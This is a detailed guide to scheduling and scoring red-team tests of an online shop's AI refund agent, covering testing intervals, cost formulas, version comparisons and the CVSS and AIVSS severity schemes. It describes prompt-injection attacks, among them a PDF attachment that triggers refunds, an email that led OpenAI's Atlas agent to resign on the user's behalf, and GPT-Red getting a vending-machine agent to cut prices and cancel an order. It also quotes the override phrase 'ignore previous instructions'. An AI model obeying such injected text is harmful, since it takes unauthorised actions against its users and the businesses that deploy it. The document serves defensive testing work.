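PCI DSS specifies testing intervals, but it exists to protect card data. A tester could therefore complete the yearly penetration test without trying to trick the agent into paying a refund, if the refund exposed no card details. The shop could ask the same testers to add its agent to the scope, which would probably cost less than a separate engagement.

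DORA's threat-led test is the most demanding in the comparison. Testers imitate the attackers a particular firm is likely to face and work against its live systems. The long preparation this takes helps explain the three-year interval. DORA separately requires most financial firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Even a year is long for an agent, because the model it runs on can change much sooner. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 came out about two months apart, so a bank that kept its agent on the newest model would have changed models within a quarter.

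The EU code and the Illinois audits cover the companies that supply the model. The shop can read what those companies publish, but neither set of rules leads anyone to test the shop's refund tool. AIUC likewise says that, in its own field, an assessment of the underlying model can't establish whether a configured deployment has suitable controls.

### Is quarterly the norm?

Quarterly testing is a common recommendation for agents, but it isn't the norm. AIUC-1 sets it as the minimum frequency, Microsoft suggests it for high-risk agents, and *Portal Walkthrough* uses it for its middle tier. These recommendations cover different work, since AIUC-1 calls for third-party tests while Microsoft mostly means scans. For lower-risk agents, Microsoft suggests testing every six months. HITRUST asks for assessments at least yearly, and AWS gives no number for human-led exercises.

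The reasons given for these intervals are sensible but vague. Microsoft says that agents' behaviour changes over time and calls its intervals a "reasonable starting cadence". AWS warns that controls degrade as attack techniques evolve and configurations drift. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies through AIUC-1, explains the quarterly tests as a way to keep up with changes in AI risks and mitigations. *Portal Walkthrough* gives no reason for its intervals. These arguments support repeating the tests, but they would support an interval of one month or five months equally well.

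None of the four cites data to support its testing interval, and FedRAMP's rules don't explain how it chose its numbers either. Useful evidence would come from retesting the same agents after, say, one, three and six months and counting the new failures each time.

Loss records might have helped, but Dattani says that insurers have too few of them, and that most major carriers have filed exclusions for AI risks while they wait. He adds that even three years of records would be of little use, because losses from ChatGPT wouldn't help anyone insure a newer kind of agent. If he is right, a fixed testing interval based on past losses would also soon be out of date.

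The quarterly interval may simply come from the business calendar. Companies report by quarter, and PCI DSS had accustomed security teams to quarterly scans long before anyone deployed an agent. Microsoft and AWS also promote their own testing products in their guidance, and AIUC charges for certification. The interval may still be right, but their agreement is weak evidence for it because all three have a commercial interest in testing. A fixed date is useful because people tend to put off tests without one, and an auditor can easily check whether a scheduled test took place.

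A testing interval also doesn't determine how thorough each test is. *Portal Walkthrough* uses the example of an investment advice bot in the strictest tier, which is tested with 25 prompt injection scenarios a month. The instructions don't call for repeating scenarios. If each runs once and all 25 attacks fail, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 11%. A full year of clean results would lower that bound to 1%, but only if the bot hadn't changed during the year.

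The playbook's sample attacks are also all messages a user would type into the chat, such as a request to ignore previous instructions, and testers judge the result from the agent's reply. The attack on the shop comes in an attachment instead, and it can trigger a refund while the agent's reply looks normal. A team that followed the samples closely could test every month for years without finding it.

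## Choosing an interval and testing after changes

The published intervals come without supporting data, so an organization has to work out its own. A good starting point is the exposure window, the time from when a flaw appears until it is mitigated or fixed, because an attacker can exploit the flaw during that time.

### How long a flaw stays open

Suppose the shop tests every T days and flaws appear evenly over time. On average, a new flaw then appears T/2 days before the next test. If each test finds a given flaw with probability d, finding it takes 1/d tests on average, which adds (1/d − 1) full intervals to the wait. Someone then needs R days to fix it. The mean exposure window is:

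T/2 + T(1/d − 1) + R = T(1/d − 1/2) + R

| Days between tests (T) | Chance of finding the flaw (d) | Days to fix (R) | Mean window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 14 | 59 days |
| 90 | 1 | 7 | 52 days |
| 30 | 1 | 14 | 29 days |
| 90 | 0.5 | 14 | 149 days |
| 30 | 0.5 | 14 | 59 days |

With quarterly tests, cutting the fixing time from 14 days to 7 shortens the window by only a week, while switching to monthly tests shortens it by 30 days. A strict fixing deadline achieves little when tests are rare, because most of the window has passed before anyone knows about the flaw. With weekly tests, fixing would take up 14 of the window's 17.5 days, so a shorter deadline would be well worthwhile.

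The value of d depends partly on the number of attempts. A test with 25 attempts would find the shop's 3% attachment flaw only 53% of the time, whereas one with 200 attempts would almost always find it. But if the shop split those 200 attempts across three monthly runs, the average wait for detection would fall from 45 days to about 20. Unless each run takes a lot of work to set up, frequent small tests are better for finding flaws that appear between tests.

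The formula assumes that each test has a fresh chance of finding the flaw. If the shop sends the same PDFs every month, a flaw that none of them can trigger will stay open indefinitely. An average d of 0.5 is therefore misleading if the tests always find the same half of the flaws.

### The cheapest interval

More frequent tests shorten the window but cost more. Let c be the cost of one test, λ the number of new flaws per day, and h the harm that one open flaw does per day. The average daily cost is:

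c/T + λh[T(1/d − 1/2) + R]

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T* = √(c / (λh(1/d − 1/2)))

Suppose a human-led exercise costs $20,000, four new flaws appear each year, and an open flaw costs the shop $2,000 a day. The cheapest interval is then about 43 days if every exercise finds every flaw, and 25 days if each exercise has a 50% chance of finding a given flaw (d = 0.5). The fixing time R doesn't affect the interval, because it adds the same harm however often the shop tests.

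The $20,000 is the only figure the shop could take from an invoice. It has to guess λ because it can count only the flaws it has found. It could estimate d by planting known flaws in the test copy and seeing how many the testers find, though planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. The harm is the hardest to estimate. $2,000 a day could mean 40 wrongful refunds of $50, or a 1% daily chance of a data leak that costs $200,000. The attachment flaw probably does less than $2,000 of harm a day, since at a 3% success rate, getting 40 refunds would take more than 1,300 emails a day.

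The square root limits the effect of a bad estimate. If the true harm is four times the estimate, the calculated interval is only twice as long as it should be. Using an interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the combined cost of testing and waiting by 25%. In the example with d = 1, quarterly exercises would cost 29% more than exercises every 43 days. Several errors in the same direction are more serious. If both λ and h were four times too low, the interval would be four times too long and the cost would more than double.

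### Matching the test to the change

The weakest assumption in both formulas is that flaws appear evenly over time, because many arrive with changes. If someone connects a new tool the day after a quarterly test, any flaw it introduces will go undetected for 89 days. If all four of the year's flaws came with four known changes, testing on the day of each change would require no more tests than quarterly testing and would cut the average window from 59 days to 14. Testing before release would be better still, because customers would never be exposed to the flaws.

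But the shop may make a hundred changes a year, and it can't pay for a human-led exercise after each one, so it needs to match the test to the change. A full test covers all 120 cells, and a partial test covers the cells the change could affect. A regression test reruns the stored set of past attacks, and the shop runs it after every change, including those that need a larger test. The costs below use the earlier plan of 200 or 300 automated attempts per cell at five cents each.

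| Change | Test | What the shop runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Full | All 120 cells, for $1,500 |
| System prompt | Full if the edit concerns tools, refunds or identity, otherwise regression | All 120 cells, or the stored attacks |
| Tool or connector | Partial | The 20 tool description cells, and every goal the tool could serve |
| Data source | Partial | The 20 cells for that entry point, for $250 |
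| Permission | Partial if wider, regression if narrower | For a higher refund limit, the 30 refund cells, for $450 |
| Filter setting | Partial | New attacks through every entry point the filter covers |
| New public attack technique | Partial | The technique in all 24 pairs of entry point and goal, for $300 |

A new tool or data source may also add cells to the list.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a company's own examples, should count as a change of model version. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that fine-tuning a model for one task may change what it refuses on other tasks, and that combining several adapters (small add-ons to a model's weights) may invalidate the safety tests of each.

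A small edit to the prompt can have a large effect. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Gemini 2.5 through a calendar event, and their best attack succeeded 94.6% of the time. When they followed the retrieved text with a warning not to expose private information, the rate fell to 6.2%. In tests on the previous model, a description of such attacks placed before the retrieved text had helped much less. Someone tidying the shop's prompt could easily delete or move a line like this without realising what it did.

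Data sources can change in ways that people may not recognise as changes of content. In *BrowseSafe++*, a collection of attacks on browser agents, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that converting a web page to another format may remove or alter an injection. The shop should therefore rerun its attachment cells if it replaces the library that turns PDFs into text.

Filters tend to change because they interfere with legitimate use. When the same researchers asked general-purpose models to detect injections, even the highest-scoring one, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. Someone would soon loosen a filter that blocked that many genuine customers, and might not think to tell the testers.

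### Changes the shop isn't told about

A supplier can also change a model without the shop's knowledge. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) announced a newly trained version of the model behind its browser agent, Atlas, after all users already had it. The update was meant to improve security, but any company that had tested Atlas earlier then had results for a model its staff no longer used.

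The shop should choose a fixed, dated model version if the supplier offers one, log the version identifier returned with each reply, and ask for a contract term requiring notice of model changes. These precautions won't reveal a change made under the same version name. To detect one, the shop can repeat an attack whose normal success rate it knows and check whether the rate shifts.

Suppose a stored attack works 10% of the time on a test copy of the agent with its filters switched off. In 200 attempts a night, it should succeed about 20 times. If the shop investigates whenever it counts 33 or more successes in a night, chance will cause a false alarm about once a year. A model change that doubled the rate to 20% would trigger the alarm on the first night about nine times in ten. The attempts cost $10 a night. A sudden fall in successes also needs investigating, since it suggests the model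 has changed and the other test results may no longer apply.

This is useful only if the attack works some of the time. An attack that always fails can't show that a model has become more resistant, and may not show that it has become slightly less resistant.

### How much a model update matters

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare model versions. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini before and after training it to resist injections. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports the success of "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the model's own reasoning. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested different models in the same agent software, using scenarios such as planting damaging admissions in legal filings. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models against jailbreaks, in which the user directly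 asks for harmful content.

| Update | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 | Old injections, replayed | 92% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 | Adaptive, through email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 | Adaptive, through a calendar event | 100% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Fake chain-of-thought | Over 95% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's agent software | Indirect injection | 66.2% | 58.1% |
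| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, in OpenClaw | Indirect injection | 65.0% | 59.1% |
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | Jailbreaks | 5.76% | 2.72% |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | Jailbreaks | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Most of these updates improved resistance, but by very different amounts, and the last one made it worse. In Franco's tests, a single persuasive rewording succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1, even though the same update roughly halved the success rate of a more elaborate search for child-safety jailbreaks. A company therefore can't assume that a minor release is at least as safe as the previous one, since this one was more vulnerable to the attack that took the least effort in the study.

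Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. He considers the direction of the change better supported than its size. Fable 5 also left far more prompts unanswered. Among the prompts each model answered, the elaborate search succeeded at fairly similar rates (9.7% and 12.1%), but the gap for persuasion remained. These were jailbreaks of a model without tools, so they are only indirect evidence about an agent like the shop's.

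Changing supplier can affect an agent's robustness to attack more than updating a model does. In OpenClaw, indirect attacks succeeded 59.1% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 12.5% with Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger gap than between the two GPT versions. Dziemian and colleagues similarly found that model family and training affected robustness more than capability did.

The Gemini rows also show how a fixed set of attacks can exaggerate an improvement. When Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 with 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell by 74 percentage points. They then developed new attacks against 2.5, and one worked almost every time in the calendar scenario. They acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had only reused the old attacks.

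Microsoft recommends that each recurring scan include the original attacks and any developed since. This is good advice, but if an agent fails a new attack after a model update, that doesn't show the update made it less secure, because the old model might have failed too. Microsoft nevertheless describes such a failure as a security regression. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives a similar warning about comparing its results with those of the previous release. The average increase in unsafe responses under attack was 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in the previous release, but the two releases used different models, prompts, attacks and evaluators.

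The shop needs to run the same attacks on the old and new versions, with the same rule for success, to find out what an update changed. It should therefore keep the old version available for as long as the supplier allows. It also needs attacks developed against the new version to find out how exposed it is now.

### A schedule in layers

No single test does all of this at a reasonable cost, so the shop should run three kinds on different schedules.

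The regression suite runs on every deployment. If it contains 50 stored attacks and the shop runs each one 20 times, it costs $50 and can finish before the release goes out. It is meant to catch old flaws that have returned, so a clean result is poor evidence of safety. In *BrowseSafe++*, replayed injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks, but after an automated attacker adapted them to the target, they succeeded 78.79% of the time on average. That attacker could study a record of the agent's actions, which most outsiders couldn't, but even a much weaker attacker would probably do better than replay.

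Automated adaptive attacks run continuously. A complete run of all 120 cells costs $1,500. With d = 1 and the same guesses for λ and h as before, the interval formula gives about 12 days between complete runs, so the shop could run about 2,500 attempts a night. After a change, the affected cells would go to the front of the queue.

Human-led exercises happen periodically, because they cost far more. Any attack the testers find can then join the other two layers.

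The interval formula assumes each kind of test is the only one in use. In practice, the nightly attacks find some of the flaws that humans would otherwise have to find, so the human exercises can be further apart than the 43 days calculated earlier.

### OpenAI's browser agent

Atlas can read and click on web pages as its user would, so a malicious email or website can reach it during ordinary work. For the December 2025 update, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. This model could send a draft attack to a simulator, see how the agent would reason and act, and revise the draft several times before finalizing it. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outside users, so its model had an advantage over outside attackers.

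One attack it found was an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks that worked and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. It didn't publish success rates from before and after the update or say how long the work took, so outsiders can't calculate the exposure window.

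The company has continued to build stronger attackers and has used them in training every production model since GPT-5.3. The latest it has described, GPT-Red, learned by competing against defending models that were also improving. In OpenAI's own copy of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. It also attacked an agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office and had similar powers to the shop's agent. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the vending machine agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

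OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of direct injections from GPT-Red, which also generated attacks for the model's training. In the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic reported the same month, attacks on the same model succeeded within 15 attempts 20% of the time. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a good reason not to judge a model mainly by the attacker that helped to train it.

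In September 2026 OpenAI followed something close to the layered schedule for GPT-6 Astra. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers, alongside human testing. OpenAI also offers an optional setting that limits what a successful attack can do by restricting or turning off features such as live web access (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). It extended the setting to personal accounts in June.

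### Google's Gemini

At Google, Shi and colleagues found their first successful injections by hand, but they couldn't keep up with the pace of model development or the variation between runs. Google DeepMind (2025) also calls manual searching slow and inefficient. The team therefore built automated attacks that run continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Including past versions allows direct comparison between models.

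A highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to develop. The tests left out the extra safeguards that real products have, so the success rates apply to the model, not to products such as Gmail.

Google's product teams have since built their own versions of the process. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes automated attacks on the browser's agent from malicious test websites. Engineers see the attack success rate immediately after making a change, which helps them catch regressions. Security researchers write the initial attacks, and engineers use language models to expand the set. They prioritize entry points that reach many people, such as advertisements and social media posts, and attacks that could cause lasting harm, such as through payments.

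*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists four ways Google finds new attacks on its office applications: human testers, automated testing, rewards for outside researchers, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates, assign an owner and generate variants. They then run an end-to-end simulation with and without a new defence to measure its effect. Gavish gives no success rates, so it's hard to judge how well this process works.

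The shop can't retrain Gemini or GPT, but it can copy most of OpenAI's and Google's other practices. It can use a program to adapt attacks to its agent, test each change straight away, and compare results with and without a defence. Neither company gives an interval for human exercises in these accounts, so the shop can't copy one from them.

### Why the calendar still matters

If the shop tested only after its own changes, an unchanged agent might go untested for years while attackers improved. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation fraudsters use on people. One 2025 example, a polite email about restructuring materials, worked in 50% of tests with a particular user request. *BrowseSafe++* also needed new categories, including fake policy updates and fake verification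 requests, because these often appeared on live websites.

Testing whenever a new attack technique becomes public covers part of this problem, if somebody at the shop follows the news. But criminals have no reason to publish a technique that still works, and staff will forget to report some changes. A test on a fixed date happens whether or not anyone has noticed a new technique or reported a change.

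Suppose three of the shop's four yearly flaws come with changes and one comes from a new attack. If the shop catches the first three by testing each change on the day of release, catches the fourth in a quarterly exercise, and fixes each flaw 14 days after finding it, the average window is about 25 days. The quarterly exercise alone would leave an average window of 59 days. If the shop tested only after changes, the fourth flaw could stay open until a later change prompted a test that found it.

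The calendar exercise then has only one flaw a year to find, so its cheapest interval doubles from 43 days to about 85. That is close to three months only because of the invented inputs. The shop can replace the guess of three in four with its own figure by running each newly successful attack on the previous version of the agent. If the attack works about as well there, the latest change probably didn't cause the flaw.

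## Rating the severity of a finding

A severity rating records how much harm a flaw could do, so that people who weren't involved in the test can decide what to fix first. Testers may find that an attachment can trigger refunds, an order field can reveal a neighbour's address and a message can get a rude reply, when the shop only has enough engineers to work on one of these flaws this week. The rating usually determines the deadline for the fix too.

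### What CVSS measures

Most security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The rater answers a fixed set of questions, some of which cover how hard the flaw is to exploit: whether an attacker can reach the system over a network, how complex the attack is, whether it needs special conditions, what access the attacker must already have, and whether another person has to do something. The rest cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in systems connected to it.

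OWASP explains that for CVSS 4.0, experts sorted the possible sets of answers into groups of similar severity and gave each group a score. The calculator looks up the flaw's group and subtracts a little from that group's score if the flaw is milder than the worst one in the group. The result runs from 0 to 10, with Medium starting at 4.0, High at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0.

For the attachment finding, the attacker works over the network, the attack is simple, and nobody else has to act. A refund requires an order, so the attacker must be a customer, which counts as low privileges. The attack changes some payment records, which counts as a low loss of integrity. These answers give a score of 5.3, or Medium. OWASP gives the same answers and score for a fault that leaves gaps in an agent's logs.

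### Where agent findings fit badly

The harm an agent can do depends on its permissions, but CVSS has no metric for the amount of money at risk. If the agent's refund limit rose from $200 to $20,000, a rater could argue that the loss of integrity was now high, which would raise the score to 7.1. A limit of $2 million would get the same score, because high is the top level.

CVSS also has no metric for a measured success rate. A malicious PDF that works against the agent 3% of the time and one that works every time could easily get the same score.

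The third problem is that most agent findings will never get a CVE number. Many of the flaws that AgentFuzz found got CVE numbers because other people run the same open-source code. But the shop's flaw depends on the shop's own prompt, tools and permissions, so no outsider will publish a score for it, and services that estimate how likely criminals are to exploit a catalogued flaw don't cover it. Even *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, an online tool for rating flaws in agents, starts its workflow with CVEs from a vulnerability scanner.

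### How AIVSS works

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to add what CVSS leaves out. The latest version appears to be 0.8, which Huang (2026), one of the project's leaders, announced in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

The method starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and treats the gap between that score and 10 as room for extra risk. Ten traits of the agent determine how much of the gap to add:

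AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (F/10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × M

The Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS) is the amount added. F is the sum of the ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1.

T, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the first two values close together because a prompt injection is often plain text that anyone can copy, and because other AI systems can turn a description of a flaw into an attack. A successful red-team attack counts as a working demonstration, so the shop will rarely use the 0.50 value.

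The mitigation factor, M, is 1.00 for weak or absent mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation. OWASP chose the provisional 0.67 by consensus and expects to adjust it once organisations report how well their mitigations work.

### Scoring the refund finding

Suppose the refund tool's code caps each refund at $200. The agent then scores 5.5 out of 10 on the factors.

| Factor | What scores 1 | The shop's agent | Score |
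|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live systems without approval | Pays refunds alone | 1 |
| Tools | Broad, powerful tools | Can pay refunds, but only up to $200 | 0.5 |
| Language | Natural language directly drives tool use | Acts on customers' emails | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals drive its decisions | Uses only orders and shop policy | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Varies widely, with weak guardrails | May treat identical emails differently | 1 |
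| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | Logs its tool calls but not its reasons | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps memory across sessions | Keeps memory notes | 1 |
| Identity | Changes roles while running | Uses one fixed account | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Takes part in complex coordination | Works alone | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or code | Cannot | 0 |

The shop has a working attack and no mitigation yet, so T is 0.97 and M is 1:

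AARS = (10 − 5.3) × 0.55 × 0.97 = 2.5

AIVSS = (5.3 + 2.5) × 1 = 7.8

That makes the finding High. Some accounts of AIVSS still give the formula from version 0.5, which averages the two parts:

AIVSS = (CVSS + F)/2 × T

The older factor list had "goal-driven planning" where the new one has "language". The shop's agent follows a short, predictable sequence of steps, so it scores 0.5 for planning and F falls to 5.0. The severity score is then (5.3 + 5.0)/2 × 0.97 = 5.0, or Medium.

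OWASP chose the average because it considered the technical flaw and the agent around it equally important. But this means that even the worst possible flaw, with a CVSS score of 10, would score below 5 in a system with none of the ten traits. The worked examples in version 0.5 also contain arithmetic errors. For an attack that misuses an agent's tools, the ten listed factor scores add up to 7.0, but the document gives 8.5, which raises the final score from 8.0 to 8.7. Anyone comparing scores should therefore check which version produced them.

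### A bigger refund, or a person who approves it

For the $20,000 limit below, the shop rates the loss of integrity as high and raises the tools factor to 1. When a person must approve each refund, the autonomy factor falls to 0. The new formula also applies the 0.83 for partial mitigation, because the approver sees only a summary written by the agent and nobody has tested whether a false summary would fool the approver.

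| Refund limit | Approval needed | CVSS | AIVSS 0.5 | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | No | 5.3 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| $200 | Yes | 5.3 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| $20,000 | No | 7.1 | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| $20,000 | Yes | 7.1 | 5.6 | 7.1 |

Without approval, a hundredfold increase in the possible loss raises the new score by one point, and the finding stays High. If the rater kept the integrity loss at low, the score would rise only to 8.0. All four cases are Medium under the old formula.

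Approval lowers the new score by 1.7 points at either limit, partly because the formula counts it twice, once under autonomy and again as mitigation. If the shop could show that its approvers reliably caught false summaries, the factor of 0.67 would lower the $200 case to 4.9, below the CVSS score of 5.3, which OWASP describes as the baseline risk floor. Strong mitigation also caps every score at 6.7 (10 × 0.67), so no flaw can be rated High.

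Without mitigation, the new formula has the opposite problem. For the shop's agent, it simplifies to roughly 5.3 + 0.47 × CVSS, so no flaw can score below 5.3 and any flaw with a CVSS score of 3.5 or more is rated at least High. All ten of OWASP's worked examples end up High or Critical, including one with a CVSS score of 2.1, so the rating gives little help in choosing what to fix first.

OWASP advises teams to rank findings by AIVSS because an agent's traits can change the order that CVSS would give. This can happen when the findings come from different agents. But if a team has only one agent and uses the same factor scores, T and M for every finding, the findings stay in their CVSS order.

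### Adding up scores that are only ranks

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. They rank findings by severity, but the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore tells users not to average scores across findings, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are Critical. It does want users to act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2, because those scores fall in different bands.

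This is sound advice, but it also counts against the formula, which adds ten ordinal scores with equal weight and multiplies the total. If the shop deleted its agent's memory, the score would fall from 7.8 to 7.4. Requiring approval would lower it by the same amount if that changed only the autonomy factor. But an approver might stop the attachment attack, while deleting the memory would not, because the attack doesn't use it.

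The band boundaries are no more precise than the decimals. With a CVSS score of 5.3, adding half a point to one factor can raise an agent's factor sum from 3.5 to 4.0, which moves its score from 6.9 to 7.1 and its rating from Medium to High.

OWASP's December 2025 survey of its contributors gives only limited support to the scores. The contributors ranked manipulation of an agent's goals among the three most severe of ten risks and cascading failures among the two least severe, but in the worked examples goal manipulation has the lowest score (7.1) and cascading failures score 9.4. The two rankings needn't match, because each example covers only one scenario. OWASP also says the narrow spread of the survey's rankings supports a "weighted, multi-factor scoring approach", but its formula doesn't weight the factors.

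### How far two careful raters can differ

OWASP defines each factor score in a rubric but gives no figures on how often independent raters agree. The table shows how one defensible change by a second rater affects the shop's score of 7.8.

| The second rater's view | CVSS | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can place an order, so the attack needs no privileges | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Writing memory notes is full self-modification | 5.3 | 8.3 |
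| Memory is irrelevant to this attack, so persistence is 0 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| An attack that works 3% of the time depends on special conditions | 2.3 | 6.4 |

The second view is plausible, because OWASP gave a public relations agent the maximum score for self-modification when someone else had poisoned its document store. The last view may be the hardest to settle. CVSS counts conditions outside the attacker's control, including those that force repeated attempts, but that rule was meant for problems such as timing errors.

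OWASP's own ratings also vary. Between versions 0.5 and 0.8, it raised the scores for essentially the same tool misuse scenario on three of the nine factors that both versions share, by two points in total. Changed definitions may explain some of the increase. In several examples, OWASP also records user interaction because the attacker has to submit a prompt, whereas CVSS counts only actions by someone other than the attacker.

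The shop can reduce these differences by having two people rate each finding separately and discuss any answers they disagree on. It should also set the factor scores once for the whole agent and change them only when the agent changes.

### Decision trees

In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the rater answers a few questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action instead of a number. In the version for organisations that run a system, the questions are whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much harm would follow. The four possible actions are to defer the fix, schedule it, bring it forward or act immediately.

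Anyone with an email address can use the shop's agent, and a short program could send the PDF all day. Those answers are the same at either refund limit, but the harm would be low at $200 and perhaps high at $20,000. The shop could therefore decide in advance to schedule the fix in the first case and act immediately in the second. A manager can also question a particular answer more easily than a score of 7.8. But the tree still relies on judgement, and its few levels group together findings that differ a good deal.

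OWASP says its team is developing a decision tree based on SSVC for use alongside AIVSS scores, though version 0.8 of AIVSS doesn't include one. A draft from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon security centre that developed SSVC, uses an "agentic impact level" as one of its inputs. At the highest level, a compromise would threaten the organisation's survival, public safety or critical infrastructure.

CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* recommends assessing that level for the whole system, not for every flaw. This saves work and removes one source of disagreement, but it means that the refund flaw and the rude reply would get the same impact level. The shop would need another question to separate them. (US government schemes such as FedRAMP's impact ratings and the four factors in directive BOD 26-04 also sort flaws, but mainly to set deadlines.)

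### Microsoft's severity classes

A developer can also define severity classes for the flaws it expects. Microsoft (2023) announced such a scheme for AI systems so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss reports in the same terms. Under its current table, a prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without anyone clicking anything. If the victim has to click something, the injection is Important, the next class down. If the attacker can only influence the text, Microsoft treats the injection as a content issue and assesses it separately.

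The wording of Microsoft's table fits an assistant that works for one person and is hijacked by another, but here the agent works for the shop and the thief is its user. If the shop counts as the other user, the attachment finding is Critical without approval and probably Important with it. The refund limit doesn't change the class. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but the table doesn't show how much that affects the rating.

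The table excludes attacks that only extract the system prompt, so the shop would have to rate those findings some other way.

Microsoft has a rule for Windows that would suit agents well. If a flaw becomes more serious in combination with a feature that is working as designed, the flaw gets the higher rating. The shop's refund tool works as its programmers intended, and the hidden text is harmless until the agent can pay money, so rating the two separately would miss the possibility of theft.

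Other schemes rate the same type of attack differently. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for generative AI, rates prompt injection anywhere from Low to High. Microsoft (2026) said in May that it wasn't changing its severity criteria for now, even though people were finding flaws faster. If the shop changed schemes whenever a new one came out, it couldn't compare this year's ratings with last year's.

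### Where the success rate belongs

OWASP says that assessments of agents need to shift from exploitability to probability, but its formula has no input for a measured rate. The severity score for the attachment finding therefore doesn't reflect that the attack fails 97% of the time. The closest factor, non-determinism, can even lower the score when an attack becomes more reliable. If the agent obeyed the PDF every time, that factor could fall to 0 and the score would drop from 7.8 to 7.4.

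An attack's success rate is better treated as part of its likelihood than its severity. A more effective malicious PDF or a model update could change the rate overnight without changing the amount of money at risk. If a low success rate reduced the severity rating, a weak test would make a dangerous flaw look minor.

It is reasonable at some point to combine how often an attack works with how much damage it does, because a flaw that works once in a million tries shouldn't delay the repair of one that works every time. The shop can combine them as an expected loss in dollars. At 3%, 50 emails produce 1.5 refunds on average, which is $300 with the lower refund limit and $30,000 with the higher one. Even allowing for the uncertainty in the 3%, the first figure is between about $140 and $640. Unlike AIVSS scores, expected losses can be compared as ratios and added together, so a loss of $30,000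 is a hundred times as bad as one of $300, and the shop can add it to the expected loss from another flaw.

Expected losses are hard to estimate because nobody knows how many thieves will try, and a leaked address or a false message has no obvious dollar value. The shop should therefore keep a severity band for every finding and, where it can estimate expected losses, use them to order the findings within a band. For the attachment, it would record the High rating under AIVSS 0.8, all the inputs, and the 6 successes in 200 attempts. The inputs should include the $200 limit, so that whoever raises the limit knows to rate the finding again.

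## Setting deadlines for fixing findings

Now that the attachment finding has a severity rating, the shop can decide how soon to deal with it. Regulators wrote most of the published deadlines for ordinary software. For this finding, the deadlines range from 8 to 96 days.

### Thirty, ninety or a hundred and eighty days

The simplest approach sets deadlines by severity alone. Under its older rule, FedRAMP gives cloud providers 30 days from discovery to mitigate a high-risk flaw, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a low one.

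This rule is easy to remember and audit, but the deadline depends on how the finding is rated. The shop has 90 days to fix its finding under CVSS, which rates it Medium, but only 30 under AIVSS 0.8, which rates it High. The rule's one adjustment for real attacks is that a flaw in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities gets the catalogue's deadline instead of the usual one.

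*Portal Walkthrough* sets shorter deadlines of 30, 14 and 7 days. These are meant for agents, but the playbook is unofficial, so vendors and auditors have little reason to accept it.

### CISA's four questions

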